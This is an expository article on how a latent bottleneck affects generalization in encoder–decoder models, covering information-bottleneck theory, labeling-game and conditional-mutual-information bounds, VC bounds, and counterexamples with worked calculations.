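# How a latent bottleneck affects generalization in encoder–decoder learning

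## Encoders, decoders and the generalization gap

Many machine-learning models predict in two steps. An encoder turns the input, such as a photograph, into an intermediate representation called the latent. A decoder then turns the latent into an output, which may be a label such as "cat" or a reconstruction of the photograph. The latent is often smaller or noisier than the input, and any such limit on the information it can carry is called a bottleneck. Researchers have long suspected that a bottleneck helps a model perform better on new data, because the decoder cannot learn to depend on accidental details of the training examples if they never reach it. Generalization theory, which seeks mathematical guarantees about performance on new data, provides tools for checking this.

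### Training error, test error and the gap

Take classification. Each example is a pair (X, Y), an input and its true label, where Y is one of K classes. Examples come independently from a fixed distribution that nobody knows, and the training set S holds n of them. A learning algorithm takes S and returns a model W, in practice a list of parameters. A direct classifier goes from X to an output label Ŷ in one move. In the two-step setting of Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, the model has two parts, W = (W_e, W_d), and prediction runs along a chain:

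X → U → Ŷ

The encoder, with parameters W_e, produces the latent U from X, possibly with some randomness. The decoder, with parameters W_d, produces Ŷ from U alone, so no decoder can distinguish two inputs that the encoder maps to the same latent. As Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) stress in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, each layer of an ordinary feedforward network receives only the output of the layer before it. One can therefore cut the network at any layer and call the two parts encoder and decoder.

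A model's error on one example is the probability that Ŷ differs from Y. The training error averages this over the n training examples. The expected test error is its expectation over a new example from the same distribution, and the generalization gap is the second minus the first. Rearranged:

expected test error = training error + generalization gap

The "same distribution" condition matters because a model can fail on data from a different distribution even if it hasn't overfitted. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives the example of medical records. People in high-altitude cities have different blood oxygen levels from people at sea level, so a model that learned from one group may fail on the other.

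The equation also shows why a small gap alone does not make a good model. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the training set is balanced. A classifier that always answers "cat" is wrong 90% of the time on both the training set and new data, so its gap is zero. A lookup table that stores the training examples and guesses at random on anything else has no training error, a 90% test error and a gap of 0.9. A decent network might have a 4% training error and a 9% test error. Its gap of 0.05 is larger than the constant classifier's, but it is the only useful model of the three. A bottleneck can always shrink the gap by discarding too much information. If U is constant, the gap nearly disappears, but the decoder can no longer distinguish between inputs. The claim that a bottleneck "improves generalization" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that the bottleneck lowers the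 test error or only that it shrinks the gap.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The bounds measure complexity in units of information, which are bits for base-2 logarithms and nats for natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions used below.

Entropy, H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x), is the minimum average code length needed to encode the outcomes of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit (0.693 nats) per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits (0.325 nats), because long runs of heads compress well.

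KL divergence is the extra code length needed to describe draws from a distribution P with a code built for another distribution Q. It is written D(P‖Q) and equals the average, under P, of log P/Q. Coding the fair coin with a code built for the 90% coin wastes 0.737 bits (0.511 nats) per toss, while coding the 90% coin with a code built for the fair coin wastes 0.531 bits (0.368 nats), so the order of P and Q matters. If P can produce an outcome to which Q gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite, a problem that recurs whenever latents are continuous.

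Mutual information, I(U;X), is how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) minus the entropy that X still has once U is known, and also the KL divergence between the joint distribution of U and X and the distribution they would have if they were independent. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives an example in which X is a fair random bit and the encoder passes it on but flips it with some probability. With a flip probability of 10%, knowing U reduces the uncertainty about X from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so I(U;X) is 0.531 bits (0.368 nats). I(U;X) is 1 bit if the encoder never flips X and zero if it flips X half the time.

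Because the encoder receives X but not Y, its output U cannot contain more information about Y than X does, so I(U;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The theory relies heavily on this rule, called the data-processing inequality.

### Ghost samples, priors and two kinds of guarantee

A learning algorithm picks a model because its error on the training examples is low. This makes the training error a biased estimate of the expected test error, and a generalization bound has to control that bias. If someone picked the model before seeing any data, the training error would be an average of n independent numbers, each with the expected test error as its mean. With n = 10,000, the gap between the two errors would typically be less than half a percentage point.

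To analyze the generalization gap, proofs use a ghost sample S′, a second set of n examples that the algorithm never received. The average error on S′ is an unbiased estimate of the expected test error, so the expected gap equals the expected difference between the error on S′ and the error on S. The proof can then compare two finite samples instead of comparing a sample with the unknown distribution. The technique goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, credit the name to Luc Devroye and call the ghosts "entirely hypothetical", since nobody has to collect them.

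Steinke and Zakynthinou then arrange the 2n examples in pairs, each with one training example and one ghost, and let a coin toss decide the order within each pair. They measure how much information the model gives about the tosses. The lookup table gives the result of most tosses, because in about 90% of pairs it gets one example right and the other wrong, and the one it gets right must be the training example. The constant classifier gives no information about the tosses. One advantage of this measure is that each pair can contribute at most one bit, whereas a single real-valued data point can hold infinitely many.

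The other standard ingredient is a prior, a reference distribution over labels, latents or parameters. It need not express anybody's beliefs. Hellström and colleagues describe the general recipe. The model and its training data depend on each other in a complicated way, so the analyst first works out how the gap behaves under an easier distribution in which that dependence is absent, and then pays for the substitution with the KL divergence from the true distribution to the easier one. A typical result has the form

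expected test error ≤ training error + √(2 × complexity / n)

with the complexity in nats and the constant varying from theorem to theorem. At n = 10,000, a complexity of 50 nats gives a gap of at most 0.1. A complexity of 10,000 nats gives 1.41, which is vacuous, since an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway. The complexity therefore has to grow more slowly than n for more data to help.

The bound is smaller when the prior is close to what the algorithm produces, so it helps to tailor the prior to the data, and a ghost sample allows some tailoring. The prior may depend on all 2n training and ghost examples, but not on which of them were used for training. It must stay the same when specified training and ghost examples are swapped, and a prior with this property is called symmetric.

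Bounds also differ in whether they hold on average or with high probability. A bound in expectation limits the average gap over all possible training sets, so the gap on a few of them can still be large. An algorithm that generalizes perfectly on 99 training sets in 100 and has a gap of 1 on the last has an expected gap of only 0.01. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average. A high-probability bound holds for all but a fraction δ of training sets. It usually adds a term of log(1/δ) to the complexity, which grows slowly as δ shrinks, from about 3 nats at δ = 0.05 to about 7 at δ = 0.001. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that a bound on the expected squared gap also yields a high-probability bound, but one that grows much faster, like 1/δ. Many high-probability bounds still average over the algorithm's own randomness, such as its random starting point, so they do not guarantee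 a small gap for the particular network a practitioner ends up with.

### The information bottleneck

What should a good latent keep? Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, answered with a second variable that settles what is relevant. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps the words; if the words are what matters, the rest can go. In the notation that Zaidi and colleagues use, the encoder should maximize

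I(U;Y) − β I(U;X)

where β ≥ 0 sets the price of complexity. The term I(U;Y) rewards latents that are informative about the label, and I(U;X) charges for everything the latent keeps about the input. (Tishby and colleagues put β on the other term, so in their paper a large β means little compression.)

The random-bit example shows the trade-off. Let Y be a fair bit and let X be a copy of Y that is flipped 10% of the time. The table compares an encoder that passes X on unchanged, one that flips X another 10% of the time, and one that outputs a constant. Values are in bits, and the calculation is only an illustration.

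| Encoder | I(U;X) | I(U;Y) | Objective at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes X on unchanged | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.431 | 0.031 | −0.169 |
| Flips 10% of bits | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.267 | 0.054 | −0.052 |
| Constant output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact copy is best when the penalty on complexity is small, the noisy copy is best when the penalty is intermediate, and transmitting nothing is best when it is large.

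Sefidgaran and colleagues recall a classical result on codes that justifies calling I(U;X) a measure of compression: a codebook of roughly 2^(m·I(U;X)) entries is enough to describe a long block of m latents, or a block statistically equivalent to it. Describing a thousand latents from the noisy encoder takes about 531 bits. The method is popular in machine learning because this compression is thought to reduce overfitting. A model overfits when it relies on details of the input that happen to go with the right label only in the training set. An encoder trained to lower I(U;X) should discard those details first, because they contribute little to I(U;Y). The hypothesis is that among models with the same training error, those with a lower I(U;X) have a smaller generalization gap.

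Nothing in the table supports this, because every number in it comes from a known distribution and no training set is involved. The 1999 paper by Tishby and colleagues also assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is available, and leaves the problem of learning from finite samples to other work. Tishby and Zaslavsky later made the boldest version of the claim. They used finite-sample bounds in which the error of estimating I(U;Y) grows with the number of distinct latent values but does not depend on the number of possible inputs, and concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization."

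A model may still generalize well when its upper bound is large, because a large bound means only that a guarantee is missing. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved a generalization bound involving this mutual information in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, but they call controlling it one way to control performance and "not the necessary way". The experimental evidence is also disputed. According to Hellström and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks first fit the data and then compress their latents, and Saxe and colleagues replied in 2019 that the compression phase depends heavily on implementation details.

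Even the objective is still under study. An optimal latent needs at most one more value than there are possible inputs, but there are so many possible photographs that this limit barely restricts a latent for images. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (2026) examines whether a much smaller set of values, whose size depends on the labels instead, comes close to the optimum.

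### Where to measure complexity

A generalization bound for a two-step model can measure complexity in the parameters, the output labels or the latents. The decoder directly affects the first two.

The parameters W include the decoder's parameters, W_d. Measuring the information in W can overstate the model's complexity, because parameters can hold information that never affects a prediction. In an example from Steinke and Zakynthinou that Hellström and colleagues repeat, writing the training set into the insignificant digits of a parameter leaves the model's behavior almost unchanged but raises its measured complexity to the maximum. Measuring the information in the output labels on the 2n training and ghost examples avoids this problem. By the data-processing inequality, those labels cannot reveal more than the parameters do about which examples were used for training. But the decoder produces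 these labels, so a bound on their information constrains the encoder and decoder together. Sefidgaran and colleagues also warn against using such a bound directly as a training objective, since minimizing it may leave a large training error.

The encoder produces the latents U before the decoder is applied, so changing the decoder while keeping the encoder fixed does not change the distribution of U. Building on this, Sefidgaran and colleagues rely on the encoder to keep the generalization gap small and on the decoder to keep the training error small.

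The encoder and decoder learn from the same S, so they are statistically dependent, and in end-to-end training the error signal reaches the encoder through the decoder. Replacing a training example with a ghost example would therefore change the decoder as well as the latents, so the simple pairing argument no longer isolates the encoder. An encoder that passes its input on unchanged poses another problem. It learns nothing from S, and its latents contain no information about which examples were used for training, yet a decoder behind it can still memorize every training example. To control the gap for any decoder, a measure on the latents has to account for how finely they distinguish inputs, as well as what the encoder learned from S.

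## Bounding the gap by the output labels

The direct classifier, which has no latent, is the natural baseline because its error depends on the model only through its output labels. If those labels would be much the same whichever half of the 2n examples the algorithm had trained on, the gap must be small. *PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) turned this idea into a communication game in which a short message guarantees a small gap.

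### The labeling game

The players are Alice and Bob. Sefidgaran and colleagues restate the rules roughly as follows.

1. Alice receives n training examples with their true labels, plus n more inputs without labels. The extra inputs play the part of the ghost sample.
2. Bob receives all 2n inputs in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. He gets no labels and cannot tell which inputs belong to the training set.
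3. Alice sends Bob a string of bits, in a code that the two agreed on before either saw any data.
4. Bob uses the string and the inputs to guess all 2n labels.

Alice doesn't know the ghost labels either, so she can only send a rule that fits the training labels and hope it fits the ghost labels too.

Suppose Bob decodes a message and gets every training label right but b ghost labels wrong. His guesses depend only on the message and the pooled inputs, so for any given message the b errors are at fixed places in the pool. The training set is a random half of that pool. Each error has at most a 1/2 chance of falling outside the training half, given that the earlier ones did, so all b fall outside it with probability at most 2^(−b). For b = 20, that is less than one in a million.

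Alice chooses her message after seeing the training labels, so the argument has to cover every message she could have sent. It allows a message σ of |σ| bits to fail with probability 2^(−|σ|)·δ. In a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the values 2^(−|σ|) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so the total probability of failure is at most δ. Setting 2^(−b) equal to a message's allowance and solving for b gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every message that produces no training errors satisfies

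ghost error ≤ (|σ| + log₂(1/δ)) / n

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit message guarantees an error of at most 1.04% on the ghost half, while a 10,000-bit message guarantees nothing. If the labels are fair coin tosses, Alice can't get a useful guarantee by memorizing them. Any one message matches all the training labels with probability 2^(−10,000), so she needs about 2^(10,000) possible messages, and therefore about 10,000 bits, to have a good chance that one of them fits.

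The general bound also covers messages that leave some training errors. *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering* (Banerjee and Langford, 2004) explains it with a bucket of red balls for training examples and blue balls for test examples. Bob's errors are balls drawn without replacement. Suppose he draws *a* red balls and *b* blue ones. The bound rules out outcomes where *b* is so much larger than *a* that a random draw would rarely be so lopsided.

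Banerjee and Langford then applied the bound to posts from three online newsgroups, on atheism, baseball and space, with labels for half of the posts. Bob has all the inputs, so he can run a clustering algorithm, and Alice only has to send one label per cluster. With three clusters and three possible labels, that takes 3 × log₂3, or about 4.8 bits. The best of ten runs of spherical k-means gave an error of at most 4.93% with probability 0.9, whereas a constant guess would be wrong two times in three. Including the 3.3 bits needed to tell Bob which run to use raises the bound to 5.46%. For three newsgroups that were all about computers, the corresponding bound was 32.2%, because the clusters matched the topics less well.

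This is a small encoder–decoder model. The clustering is an encoder with three codes, and Alice's list of labels is the decoder. The encoder never uses a label, so Bob can reproduce it from the inputs alone and Alice does not need to include it in her message.

Using other codes in the game gives older generalization bounds. The research page *Quantitative Prediction Bounds* lists four families that the 2003 paper unifies: Occam's razor, VC dimension, sample compression and PAC-Bayes. In an Occam bound, Alice sends the index of a rule on a list fixed in advance. In sample compression, she identifies a few training examples, and Bob runs the learning algorithm on those alone. Identifying ten examples among 20,000 and giving their binary labels takes at most 153 bits. If the resulting classifier fits the whole training set, this guarantees an error of at most 1.6% at δ = 0.05.

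### Replacing the message with a KL divergence

Because the game handles one message at a time and must cover the worst case, its general bound involves sums of binomial coefficients that are hard to work with. Sefidgaran and colleagues instead imagine m independent repetitions of the experiment, each with its own training set, ghost sample and model, and encode all the output labels together. They call a rate R achievable if a codebook of about e^(mR) entries, fixed in advance, contains the complete table of output labels with probability approaching 1 as m grows. R is the average description length per experiment, measured in nats because the codebook size is a power of e.

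Both players now have the true labels of all 2n examples, in an order that hides which half is the training set, and the message describes the model's output labels instead of the true ones. Describing a classifier that is always right takes no bits, because Bob already has its answers. Describing one that always answers "cat" takes none either. Description length grows only when the model treats training and ghost examples differently.

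The shortest achievable description is at most the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the 2n output labels, given the true labels, and the best symmetric prior. How symmetric the prior must be depends on how one hides the training set among the 2n examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou swap examples at random within training–ghost pairs, which gives 2^n arrangements. One can instead shuffle all 2n examples together, so that any n of them could be the training set. For n = 2, swapping within pairs gives four arrangements and a full reshuffle gives six. A prior that stays the same under every reshuffle also stays the same under every swap within pairs, so full reshuffling allows fewer priors and can never shorten the description. However, it gives a better bound when the training error is low.

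With swaps inside pairs, Theorem 1 of the paper states that

expected gap ≤ √(2R / n)

The proof first changes the distribution and then counts over swaps. The change of distribution uses a standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any quantity f and any distributions P and Q,

average of f under P ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln(average of e^f under Q)

Here P is the true distribution of the output labels, Q is a symmetric prior, and f is the ghost error minus the training error, multiplied by a positive number λ. The average of f under P is λ times the expected gap, and D(P‖Q) equals R if Q is the best symmetric prior.

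Under Q, the labels no longer depend on which half is the training set. If the model is right on one member of a pair and wrong on the other, the error is equally likely to be on either side, and the pair adds λ/n or −λ/n to f with equal probability. The average of e^(λ/n) and e^(−λ/n) is at most e^(λ²/2n²). If the model gets both members right or both wrong, the pair adds nothing. Multiplying over n pairs and taking the logarithm gives at most λ²/2n, so

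expected gap ≤ R/λ + λ/(2n)

The best choice is λ = √(2nR), which makes the two terms equal and gives the theorem.

### What the labels reveal about the coin tosses

With the best prior, R equals a mutual information,

R = I(J; Ŷ²ⁿ | Y²ⁿ)

where J is the list of n coin tosses, and Ŷ²ⁿ and Y²ⁿ are the output labels and true labels of all 2n examples. R therefore measures how much the output labels reveal about which examples were in the training half, to somebody who already has the true labels.

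This connects the game to the conditional mutual information of Steinke and Zakynthinou, which measures how much the whole model reveals about the tosses. In 2021, Harutyunyan and co-authors replaced the model with a function of it, such as its predictions, and called the result functional conditional mutual information (f-CMI). They also condition on the inputs. Sefidgaran and colleagues condition only on the true labels, which makes their bound slightly stronger, because knowing the inputs as well can increase what the predictions reveal about the tosses but never reduce it.

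The lookup table from the ten-class example shows how large R can get. It reveals the coin toss in about 90% of pairs, and each revealed toss adds 0.693 nats to R. At n = 10,000, R is about 6,238 nats and the bound is 1.12, while the true gap is 0.9. The bound is vacuous, although it correctly allows for a very large gap.

### A threshold classifier

R can be very small for a simple model class. Let X be a number between 0 and 1, and let the classifier output 1 if X is at least some threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold classifier can give a single point either label, but it can't give 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger, so the class has VC dimension 1.

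By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most (2en/d)^d ways when d ≤ 2n. A uniform prior over those labelings is symmetric, because reordering the points does not change the set of labelings. A deterministic classifier produces one of them, and describing one item from a uniform list of N takes ln N nats, so R is at most d·ln(2en/d). With this bound on R, Theorem 1 recovers the classical VC bound.

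For thresholds and n = 10,000, this gives R ≤ ln(2en) ≈ 10.9 nats and a gap of at most 0.047. The same formula gives 0.35 for d = 100 and 0.89 for d = 1,000, so getting a small bound for a large model class requires either far more data or a better argument.

Analyzing the learning algorithm instead of the whole class can give a better bound on R. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when X is at least some τ*, and the algorithm places its threshold at the smallest training input with label 1. On average, about one ghost input falls between τ* and the learned threshold. The classifier mislabels it, which reveals that it is a ghost example, so R is only about one bit. The table compares this with other ways to bound R, using illustrative calculations at n = 10,000.

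| Prior on the 2n output labels | R in nats, at most about | √(2R/n) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coin tosses | 13,863 | 1.67 |
| Uniform over 2en labelings (VC bound) | 10.9 | 0.047 |
| Uniform over the 2n + 1 labelings that thresholds can produce | 9.9 | 0.045 |
| Best symmetric prior for the algorithm just described | 0.69 | 0.012 |

The first row gives the result for a prior under which the labels are independent. If the two classes are equally common, each of the 20,000 labels takes one bit to send. But Bob has the inputs, and once he sorts them, the labels are a run of zeros followed by a run of ones. Alice then only has to send him the position of the change, which takes 14.3 bits.

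Mutual information between a single input and its output label has the same weakness. Sefidgaran and colleagues show that, with an independent prior matched to the label frequencies, the training half of R becomes n times the empirical version of I(X;Ŷ). For a deterministic classifier with balanced output labels, I(X;Ŷ) is one bit whether the classifier uses one threshold or a million. It also doesn't shrink as n grows. The independent-prior bound is 1.67 at both n = 10,000 and n = 10 million, while the VC bound for thresholds falls from 0.047 to 0.0019.

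### A faster rate at low training error

The square root in Theorem 1 makes no use of the training error. A learner with no training errors should get a stronger guarantee, as it does in the labeling game, where the error bound shrinks like 1/n for a message of fixed length. Theorem 3 recovers this rate by reshuffling all 2n examples. It measures the distance between the two error rates with

h_D(x, x′) = 2h((x + x′)/2) − h(x) − h(x′)

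where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The function is zero when the two error rates are equal and grows as they move apart. It is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between two such coins. For n ≥ 10, the theorem states that

n · h_D(expected test error, expected training error) ≤ R + ln n

with R now computed for priors that stay the same under every reshuffle.

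The change of distribution works as before, with n·h_D in place of λ times the gap, but the counting is different. Suppose the model makes V errors among the 2n examples. In a random split, the chance that j of them fall in the training half is C(n,j)·C(n,V−j)/C(2n,V), where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Since C(n,j) is roughly e^(n·h(j/n)), this chance is roughly e^(−n·h_D), with h_D evaluated at the error rates of the two halves. Averaging e^(n·h_D) over all splits multiplies each chance by e^(n·h_D), so the exponentials nearly cancel. The sum over j is then at most n, and its logarithm is the extra ln n in the theorem.

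If the training error is zero, h_D(x, 0) is at least x·ln 2, and so

expected test error ≤ (R + ln n) / (n ln 2)

For the threshold classifier, R ≤ 10.9 gives a test error of at most 0.0029, about a sixteenth of the 0.047 from Theorem 1. This advantage shrinks as the training error rises. The table uses R = 10.9 and n = 10,000, and the rows with training errors apply to thresholds on data with noisy labels.

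| Expected training error | Largest gap under Theorem 1 | Largest gap under Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| 20% | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| 50% | 0.047 | 0.045 |

The logarithms here must be natural, because C(n,j) is roughly e^(n·h(j/n)) only if h is in nats. Sefidgaran and colleagues define h_D with base-2 logarithms, which makes it 1.44 times as large, while R and ln n stay in nats. The inequality can fail in these mixed units, as it does for the lookup table, whose R under full reshuffling is about 1.05 nats per training example. With h_D in bits, the theorem would limit the table's test error to 73%, but the actual error is 90%. With everything in nats, the limit is 90%, nearly equal to the actual error, whereas Theorem 1 gave a vacuous 1.12. For the threshold classifier, the mixed units give 0.0020 instead of 0.0029. Mixing the units changes the constant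 but not the 1/n rate.

Both theorems bound the average gap, and the paper also proves high-probability versions. With zero training error and δ = 0.05, the threshold classifier's error on the ghost sample is at most 0.0033, after the same correction of units. But because the ghost sample is finite, its error can be lower than the expected test error by chance. To account for this, the paper adds a term of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.012 at the same δ. This term shrinks only like 1/√n, so with this conversion the fast rate applies to the ghost-sample error but not to the expected test error.

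### Why the output labels make a poor training penalty

In a two-step model, R depends on both the encoder and the decoder. The pairwise R for an encoder that passes its input on unchanged is zero with a constant decoder and 6,238 nats with a lookup table, so a developer can't determine from R alone whether the encoder needs a tighter bottleneck.

A developer also can't just train the model to make R small, because the constant classifier has R = 0 but a training error of 90% in the ten-class example. Adding the training error to the objective rules out that solution, but the developer still can't compute R, which is an average over training sets and ghost samples they don't have. A practical penalty would have to compare the output labels on the available training examples with a chosen prior, and the simplest priors would penalize correct answers.

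Suppose the prior is uniform over the ten classes. A model that gives the correct class probability 1 on every training example has no training error and incurs a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, per label. Lowering that probability to 0.9 and spreading the rest evenly over the other classes reduces the penalty to 1.76 nats but raises the training error to 10%. Random guessing incurs no penalty but is wrong 90% of the time. A stronger penalty therefore pushes the decoder further from the labels it should fit. A penalty on the latents avoids this because it does not penalize the decoder's choice of label.

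## Bounding the gap by mutual information

A limit on the latents restricts every decoder, whatever labels it assigns. The effect is easiest to calculate when a developer fixes the encoder before looking at the training data.

### Counting the decoders

Suppose a fixed encoder can produce only 64 different latents, or codes, and there are 10 classes. A deterministic decoder is then a table with one label per code, so there are 10^64 possible decoders. For any one of them, picked in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap larger than t to e^(−2nt²). As with Alice's messages in the labeling game, the argument has to cover every decoder that training might pick, so a union bound adds up the probabilities. With M codes and K classes, the total is K^M · e^(−2nt²). Setting it equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

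gap ≤ √((M ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

In this illustrative calculation, the gap is at most 0.039 at n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. This limit holds however the developer trains the decoder. It also holds for decoders that pick labels at random, because a random decoder's gap is an average of the gaps of individual tables.

The limit grows quickly with the size of the latent because every extra bit doubles the number of codes. With 1,024 codes (10 bits) the limit is 0.15, with 16,384 it is 0.61, and with 65,536 it is a vacuous 1.23. A latent made of 100 binary features has 2^100 codes, but many of them may rarely occur, and rare codes add little to I(U;X). Several researchers therefore tried to replace the number of codes with the information they carry.

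### From codes to bits

Training an encoder on the information bottleneck objective requires estimating I(U;Y) from frequencies in the training set. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, bounded the error of this estimate in both directions. Tishby and Zaslavsky restate one half of the result: the true value exceeds the estimate by at most an amount of order MK/√n. With 64 codes, 10 classes and 50,000 examples, MK/√n is 2.9, while the labels contain at most 2.3 nats of information. The bound is therefore vacuous here unless its hidden constant is well below 1. Counting decoders gave a useful bound on the same problem. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, conclude from such bounds that the weight on I(U;X) should stay above zero when the sample is finite, because a latent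 with fewer values makes the estimates more reliable.

Tishby and Zaslavsky then argued that the effective number of codes is about 2^I(U;X) rather than M. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and co-authors turned the idea into a conjecture about the gap, which Kawaguchi and colleagues quote in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*:

gap ≤ √((2^I(U;X) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

with I(U;X) in bits. If an encoder uses its 64 codes so unevenly that they carry only 3 bits, the conjectured limit at n = 50,000 is 0.011, against 0.026 for an encoder that uses them all equally often. Removing one bit from the latent would roughly halve the number of examples needed.

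The argument for 2^I comes from coding theory, where almost every long block of symbols belongs to a "typical set" of roughly equally likely blocks. Tishby applied this to single inputs, reasoning that if an image consists of many nearly independent patches, almost every image should belong to a typical set of about 2^H(X) images. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, explain why this fails. Blocks become typical only as they grow longer, which also increases their entropy, but the bound is useful only if the entropy stays small. For example, they consider an image of about a billion pixels, each white with a probability of one in a billion. Its entropy is only about 31 bits. A typical image would have exactly one white pixel, but 26% of the images have two or more.

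For two classes and a fixed encoder, their own theorem supplies a valid bound in terms of the entropy H(U), which equals I(U;X) if the encoder is deterministic. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most ε as soon as

n ≥ (2^(6H(U)/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Because ε appears in the exponent, the guarantee improves very slowly with more data. At n = 50,000, it limits the gap to about 0.45 for a latent with one bit of entropy and about 0.80 for two bits. A latent with exactly two codes also has at most one bit of entropy, yet counting decoders limits its gap to 0.007.

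This difference reflects a weakness of entropy as a measure, so better proof techniques can't remove it entirely. Suppose one latent value occurs 99% of the time and the other 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 2^92 rare values. The entropy is only one bit. (The paper prints 2^94 rare values, but its formula gives 2^92.) If the rare values have arbitrary labels, a decoder has to see about half of them to get its error below 0.5%, which takes more than 2^91 examples. The rare values can never account for more than one percentage point of error, but the example still rules out any guarantee that depends on entropy alone and shrinks quickly toward zero as the number of examples grows.

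### An encoder that memorizes the training set

The conjecture fails much more badly when the encoder learns from the same data as the decoder. In one example, two classes are equally common, the input determines the label, and there are so many possible inputs that a new one almost never matches a training example. The encoder stores the training set and outputs the label, 0 or 1, for a training input and 0 for any other input. The decoder repeats the latent.

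This model makes no training errors and is wrong half the time on new data, so its gap is 0.5. But U has only two values, so I(U;X) is at most one bit, and the conjecture would limit the gap to 0.0075 at n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. I(U;X) is actually almost zero, because nearly every new input produces a 0. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) formalizes this observation that an encoder can memorize the training labels while its latent has no information about a fresh input.

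The original counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues specifies the encoder only on the training inputs, where the latent equals the label, and measures information on the training data instead of the true distribution. With balanced classes, I(U;X) and I(U;Y) both equal one bit. The memorizing encoder is therefore an optimal solution to the information bottleneck problem on the training set, since it keeps everything about the label and nothing else. Because the encoder's behavior on other inputs is left open, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues invoke the "no free lunch" theorem to conclude that the test error can be large. Unrestricted encoders with just two latent values can label any set of distinct inputs in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite.

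The pass-through encoder described earlier learned nothing from the training set, but the decoder could still memorize it. Here the encoder memorizes the training set and the decoder is trivial. A bound for a learned encoder has to rule out memorization in both the encoder and the decoder.

Two older results do apply to learned encoders, but only because of a very large constant. Besides the bound in the number of codes, Shamir and colleagues proved one in which the error of estimating I(U;Y) is at most about

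C · √(I(U;X) · log(1/δ)) · (log n)/√n

plus smaller terms, for all encoders at once. In 2018, Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega proved a similar bound for the gap in cross-entropy loss, a measure of how much probability the model gives to the true label. Their version uses I(U;X) as measured on the training data. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, cites the work of Shamir and colleagues as showing good generalization even from small samples.

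Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that in both bounds C exceeds 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest possible input. C is therefore larger than the number of possible inputs, which is 2^100 for black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels. Getting the error below ε takes roughly C² · log(1/δ) · I(U;X)/ε² examples, enough to see practically every possible image several times. With that many examples, a memorizing encoder would do no harm, because practically every test image would already have appeared in training.

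The bound in the number of codes has no such constant. Tishby and Zaslavsky leave out the half of this bound that limits how far the estimate can exceed the true value, which is the half needed to guarantee that a latent stays informative on new data. That half can't hold for every encoder that learns from the sample. For example, the memorizing encoder has only two codes, but its estimated I(U;Y) is one bit while the true value is almost zero. This undercuts Tishby and Zaslavsky's conclusion that compression is necessary for generalization, because they applied the bound to the layers of a trained network, which also learn from the sample.

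### Adding what the encoder learned

Kawaguchi and colleagues split the problem in two. Their Theorem 1 covers an encoder chosen independently of the training set, for example one that a developer has pretrained on other data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ G₃ · √((I(X;U|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n) + G₁/√n

where G₁, G₂ and G₃ stand for longer expressions that, according to the paper, grow at most logarithmically with n. The bound contains I(X;U|Y), the information that the latent keeps about the input beyond what it reveals about the label. It equals I(U;X) − I(U;Y). In the earlier random-bit example, I(X;U|Y) is 0.469 bits for the encoder that passes X on unchanged and 0.211 bits for the one that flips 10% of bits. A latent that kept the label and nothing else would score zero, while I(U;X) can reach zero only if the latent loses the label too.

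The theorem also appears to replace the exponential 2^I with I itself. The proof divides the latents into a typical set and the rest.

1. The typical set is large enough that a new latent falls outside it with probability of at most about 1/√n. Latents outside the set therefore add only about 1/√n to the gap.
2. Inside the set, the gap arises because some latents occur more or less often in the training set than they should. A concentration inequality for frequencies limits this part to roughly √(ln |T| / n), where |T| is the size of the typical set.
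3. The typical set has about 2^(I(X;U|Y) + c) members for some constant c. Taking the logarithm turns the exponential into a linear term.

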